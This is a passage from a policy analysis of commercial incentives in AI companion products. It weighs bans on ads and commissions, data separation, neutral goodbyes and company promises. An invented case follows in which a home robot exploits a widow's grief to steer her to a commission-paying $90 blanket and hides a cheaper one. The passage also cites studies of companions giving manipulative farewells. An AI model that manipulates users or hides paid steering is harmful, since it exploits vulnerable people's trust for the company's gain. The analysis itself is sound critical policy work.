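A ban on advertising in companion products would remove one reason to prolong conversations, but companies could replace ads with sales commissions. For the invented free product from earlier, with computing at 15 cents an hour, the effect of different bans would be:

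| What the law bans | Income from an extra hour | Profit after computing costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 45 cents | 30 cents |
| Ads | 25 cents | 10 cents |
| Ads and commissions | 5 cents | −10 cents |
| Ads, commissions and use of data elsewhere | 0 cents | −15 cents |

Banning ads alone would reduce a company's motive to prolong use but not remove it. If commissions were banned too, every extra hour of use would cost the company money, so it would have to charge users or stop offering the product. The main argument against banning both is that some of the loneliest people can't afford $20 a month. A public body could pay instead, as New York State does when it gives ElliQ robots to older residents.

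Paid plans are not a full solution either, since Replika and Character.ai gave manipulative replies in the farewell study without showing any ads.

Separating companion data from the shop and the ad system addresses the next step. This appears technically possible, since opting out of personalised ads worked for both Alexa and Google in tests by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues. But users had to find the setting, and it changed how the companies used the data without reducing what they held. A stronger version would keep the data in a separate system that advertising staff can't access, and have an outside auditor check it.

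Processing speech on the device protects privacy more directly, because a company can't leak or reuse a recording it never receives. However, a subscription company that pays for computing has a reason not to prolong use, and it loses that reason if the user's device does all the computing. The company would then know less about its users but have a stronger reason to keep them attached.

Users would lose nothing if chatbots said goodbye neutrally, and Flourish has shown that a companion app can do this. A regulator could cheaply repeat the farewell test on any chatbot. Neutral goodbyes would bring little benefit in most conversations but could help more when someone is trying to stop using the app for good.

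Designers could also make a companion compare products neutrally and pick the cheapest acceptable one by default. In tests by Maier and colleagues, a request to do this nearly eliminated steering. Making it the default would protect people who never think to ask, but the company would lose most of what sellers pay for, so few companies are likely to do it voluntarily.

### Companies' promises

Some companies have committed to more than the law requires. For example, OpenAI has set rules for ads in ChatGPT and promised not to optimise for time spent.

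The most valuable of these commitments is to keep ads out of the answers. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, arguing for sponsored books had far more effect than listing them first, and labels did little to reduce that effect. An assistant that shows an ad below an honest answer is therefore much safer than one that argues for a product and labels it "Sponsored".

Outsiders can partly test this promise by asking the same questions on accounts with and without ads. The commitment on time spent is much harder to check because it concerns what the company rewards during training and product development.

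The FTC can sue an American company that breaks a public promise, because doing so may be deceptive. But the company can usually withdraw a promise for the future, and a user who has confided in a companion for two years may then find it too painful to leave. Promises would protect users better if the terms in force when a user shared information continued to apply to that information.

### An invented case

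Suppose a large retailer makes a home robot that talks and remembers. Ruth, who is 74 and lives alone, has told the robot that the evenings have been hard since her husband died. When she says goodnight, it replies, "Before you go, I've found a blanket that might make the evenings easier." The blanket costs $90, and its seller pays the retailer a 10% commission, or $9. The retailer also sells a nearly identical blanket for $60, but earns no commission on it. The robot mentions neither the commission nor the cheaper blanket, and Ruth says yes, paying $30 more than she needed to.

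| Rule or remedy | Would it stop this? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FTC Act | Possibly | Hiding the payment may be deceptive |
| ROSCA | No | The blanket is a one-off purchase |
| California's SB 243 | No | It probably covers the robot, but it has no rule on sales |
| New York's and Washington's rules for minors | No | Ruth is an adult |
| EU directive of 2005 | Possibly | The robot hid the payment and used her bereavement |
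| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Probably not | Losing $30 is unlikely to be significant harm |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Possibly | The offer may be manipulative, and Ruth may count as vulnerable |
| Duty of loyalty (proposed) | Yes | The retailer put its commission before her interest |
| Ban on ads and commissions | Yes | The seller couldn't pay for the recommendation |
| Processing on the device | No | The robot could choose the blanket without sending her words anywhere |
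| Neutral goodbye | Only for the night | The robot could make the same offer at breakfast |

The retailer could address the American deception claim by having the robot say that the seller pays for the recommendation. But labels had little effect in the book experiment, so Ruth might well buy the blanket anyway.

Ruth has a better argument under European law. Under the 2005 directive, knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgment can be a sign that a trader's practice is aggressive. The robot's memory would be evidence that the retailer had information about her misfortune. But the directive also requires undue pressure, and the retailer would argue that one gentle suggestion is not pressure. Her case would be stronger if the robot had made such offers every night for a month.

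The proposed limit on profiled ads might not help Ruth, because her remark about hard evenings isn't clearly health data. If she had said she was taking medicine for depression, that would be health data. The broader ban that the Commission left out would have fitted her case much better.

Separating the robot's data from the shop would help only if it blocked data in both directions. Even if the shop had no access to Ruth's conversations, a robot with access to the shop's sponsored products could still match those products to what she says. To prevent this, the retailer would have to keep paid recommendations out of the robot altogether.

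Some of the legal limits are different if the robot's owner is ten years old. Washington's law would bar the robot from telling the child that they can stay friends only if it gets a new outfit. Under the proposed KIDS Act, the robot's default settings could not let it remember that the child had been sad the day before. But Washington's rule on purchases would not clearly cover a robot that only recommended the more expensive of two blankets.

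Ruth is also unlikely to complain, because she never learns about the $60 blanket and her bill shows only what she paid. A regulator would need the robot's conversation records and the seller's contract with the retailer to find out what happened. California's new audits might uncover this kind of practice, but they cover risks to children.
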